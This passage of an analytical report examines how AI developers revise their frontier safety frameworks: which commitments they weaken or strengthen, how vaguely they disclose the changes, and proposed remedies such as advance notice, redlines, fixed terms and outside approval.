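| Anthropic, October 2024 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| Meta, April 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
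| xAI, June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | No explanation published |
| Naver, July 2026 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% |

Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision is a typical example of a company disclosing a change vaguely. The company had defined one research threshold as AI progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", from the rates of 2020 to 2024. It deleted the number and the dates, and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. In April 2025, OpenAI reduced its promise to "continue to enable external research and government access" to a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and did not mention this in any of the twelve items in its changelog.

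Zhu also found nine cases in which a company replaced a file without changing its version label. Most of the replacements fixed typing errors or links. The exception was Meta's, in March 2025, which narrowed the scope of the whole framework from models that match or exceed the most capable ones available to only those that exceed them.

Zhu finds that 75% of material changes to existing commitments weakened them. That figure excludes 173 new commitments. If these count as strengthening, just under half of all the changes were weakenings. Neither figure is satisfactory, because both count every commitment equally, giving a promise to publish a report the same weight as a promise to stop training.

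Companies seem to mention weakenings of their commitments about as often as strengthenings, but in vaguer terms. They never mentioned 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings, a gap that could easily be chance. But they failed to fully announce 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models for much of the coding and settled the disputes without a second human coder. The models agreed well on which way a commitment had moved but less well on whether a company had announced a change fully or vaguely, so the 64% is less reliable than the 75%. Zhu has no comparable figures for other industries, and companies everywhere may describe their revisions this badly.

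### Firm promises and room to learn

The case against free revision is that a promise helps outsiders only if it constrains the company when circumstances change. If the company can withdraw it at that point, outsiders learn little from it beyond what the company intends today. If this view is right, most changes to existing promises will loosen them, and companies will drop promises that become burdensome and rarely accept a disadvantage because of something they wrote.

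Defenders of revision point out how little anyone knew when the first frameworks appeared. A company writing in 2023 could not know which tests would still be informative in 2026. If held to its early text, it might waste effort on bad tests, look for ways around them, or promise less next time. GovAI does not expect current frameworks to remain fit for purpose and thinks the industry should not settle on one approach too soon. On this view, revisions should mainly improve methods, and promises should become vaguer once the law makes them binding.

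The direction of the changes mostly supports the critics, though Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision strengthened more commitments than it weakened. The subject of the changes also matters, because better knowledge of testing readily explains changes to how companies test their models, but not changes to what they must do about the results. Zhu counted 65 of the first kind and 60 of the second. Meta made a change of the second kind. In 2025 it said it would not release a model in its "high" risk category, but its 2026 framework allows release if safeguards bring the risk down far enough. Meta disclosed the change, and better safeguards might justify it.

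The evidence on whether companies make sacrifices for safety is less favourable to the critics. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's framework had committed it to pausing development at the Critical threshold, and that the August pause was its first over safety. According to OpenAI, it stopped certain frontier training for two weeks and held back some larger runs for longer. It restarted one large run on 28 August, once new safety requirements were in place. The pause was a real sacrifice that followed a written promise, but the promise may not have caused it, because OpenAI also linked the pause to the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic paused some training that summer without any comparable promise.

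Anthropic's research threshold is consistent with both arguments. The company declared it met in November 2026, after removing most of the heavy obligations that crossing such a threshold had once triggered. Defenders of flexibility can say that strict consequences had discouraged honesty, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for dropping them. Critics can answer that the company admitted crossing the line only once doing so no longer triggered most of those obligations.

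Some revisions suggest that legal force may make companies more cautious about what they promise. In February 2026 Microsoft changed its commitment to discuss improvements to its framework from every six months to at least every twelve, "to align with regulatory obligations", which set a yearly minimum. In December 2025 xAI would deploy a model only if it was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK, but by June 2026 it had replaced that threshold with general criteria. However, 78% of changes weakened a commitment before SB 53 took effect and 72% did afterwards, so this small sample doesn't show a general increase in weakening.

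Stelling and colleagues offer another hint that companies promise more when they risk little by promising. On 16 of their 65 criteria, the best text came from outside the five leading developers, perhaps because smaller companies face less pressure to carry out what they write. But freedom to revise is not enough to get every company to make promises. DeepSeek, Mistral, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai had published no framework by June 2026, although they could have changed one whenever they liked.

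The evidence gives more support for changing tests than for changing the consequences of failing them. A developer needs to be able to replace a test that no longer measures anything, but it has less need to drop the requirement to wait once its models start failing the test.

### Staff, regulators, rivals and the public

Employees are often the only people who can see whether a company keeps a promise, so they may lose the most when that promise is withdrawn. If a company withdraws its rule on outside testing on Monday, an engineer who sees an untested model released on Tuesday has no breach to report, although the danger is the same as the week before. If the company never mentioned the change, the engineer may file a complaint about a rule that no longer exists. The Future of Life Institute found that only two of the nine companies it assessed, Anthropic and OpenAI, had published a whistleblowing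 policy.

Regulators can demand old versions and internal drafts, so a poor changelog matters less to them. It matters more that a company can carry a voluntary revision over into the document they enforce. Anthropic made its research threshold harder to meet, and sixteen days later, on 24 July 2026, it revised the corresponding threshold in its Frontier Compliance Framework. It listed the change in that document's changelog, but Zhu could not find the three earlier versions on the company's portal, so the public cannot check Anthropic's description of the changes. Zhu points out that the EU's AI Office receives every update from signatories of the Code, so it could already measure unannounced changes for all of them.

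Rival developers read one another's frameworks partly to see how lax they can be without consequences. The Future of Life Institute warns that promises conditional on competitors encourage a race to the bottom, and GovAI feared that others would copy Anthropic's February 2026 retreat. The next few revisions don't clearly show imitation. Google DeepMind's was mostly stronger, Meta's was mixed, with many additions, and xAI's was mostly weaker. But the companies may have drafted these before February, and three revisions are too few to settle the matter.

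Conditional promises can weaken accountability even if no company copies another, because when each company waits for the others, they can all carry on without breaking a promise. By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if companies in several countries, including China, stopped together under terms everyone could verify. Neither offered to go first (Anthropic's fourteen-day waiting period came later).

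Members of the public rarely read frameworks, so they depend on company announcements, journalists and grades, all of which leave out a lot. Company explanations are a poor guide even to which sections of a framework have changed, because for 49% of the sections with material changes, they did not fully identify any of those changes. None of these studies measured whether revisions had affected public trust.

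### Proposed remedies and their costs

Several possible remedies apply only to changes that weaken a commitment, so someone has to decide which changes those are. This is hard because some changes strengthen a commitment in one respect and weaken it in another. Zhu traced 306 material changes to existing commitments and found 54 of this kind.

Advance notice would keep the old text in force for a fixed period after a company announces a new one. If the hypothetical developer had been required to give ninety days' notice, version 1.1, announced on 12 May, would have taken effect on 10 August, and the June release would still have needed outside testing. NIST gave six months' notice of its encryption standard, but none of the five frameworks compared earlier promises any, and the idea seems to have no prominent advocate in AI. The drawback is that useful corrections would also have to wait.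 A company could avoid most of that delay by exempting changes that only tighten a rule.

Zhu proposes that laws on publishing frameworks should also require developers to list every material change and its direction, and suggests that a redline would satisfy this duty. When Anthropic moved from version 3.0 to 3.1, its redline marked all five material changes, but its written summaries did not fully identify two of them. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its eight revisions, but not for the largest. The EU Code requires a changelog with every update, but the changelog need not be itemised.

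Redlines take almost no effort, because software can produce them. But Zhu is too generous in treating a redline as sufficient, since Anthropic's did not make clear whether two of the five changes strengthened or weakened its commitments. Readers also have to find the important edits among the trivial ones. A list of changed commitments would be more useful, though it would take more work and people could disagree about what belongs on it. Neither a redline nor a list would stop a company from weakening its commitments.

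A rule that the stricter version governs models already in training would remove the temptation to weaken a requirement just before a launch. No framework has such a rule, and it seems to have no prominent advocate. The closest precedent is the FTC's settlement with Gateway, which kept data already collected from customers under the old privacy policy.

The main difficulty is working out which version is stricter. Anthropic's May 2026 rewrite of its novel weapons threshold was looser in one respect and tighter in another, so neither text is stricter in every case. Anthropic also put five versions into effect between February and July 2026, and a company training several models at once could have each under different rules. It would be simpler to keep each model under the version in force when its training began, with a published exception if the old rule proved harmful. Developers would still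 have to define when training begins, since they often build new models from old ones.

Requiring outside approval for revisions would protect accountability most, because a company could no longer weaken a promise on its own. The Future of Life Institute's panel wants outside verification and urges OpenAI to make its thresholds "externally enforceable", but the index sets out no procedure for approving revisions. GovAI suggests board approval for deploying very capable models, which would check releases rather than revisions and keep the decision inside the company. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can only advise on changes.

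New institutions could do this job. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body to test advanced models before deployment. The idea came from a July essay by Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, who suggested a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves. Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits, and Duball describes audits as central to the September accord at the White House. But an auditor normally checks conduct against a text and does not decide what the text should say.

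No developer appears to need outside approval to weaken its framework today. Requiring approval would slow urgent corrections and make companies share confidential reasons with the approver. The approver would also need independent funding, because a body that the developers paid for and ran might readily approve a change that suited all of them.

A developer could make a promise for a fixed term, such as outside testing for every model it releases before 1 January 2028. The end date would add nothing unless the developer also gave up its right to amend the promise until then. The White House commitments of 2023 were meant to last until regulation replaced them, and NIST puts end dates on its certificates. But no leading framework appears to use fixed terms for its main promises, and nobody prominent seems to have proposed them.

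A fixed term might appeal to companies because it limits what they can lose, as Anthropic's fourteen-day waiting period does. But the term could end at a dangerous moment, and the company could then let the commitment lapse by doing nothing. If the commitment renewed automatically unless the company published its reasons for stopping, the company would at least have to withdraw it in public.
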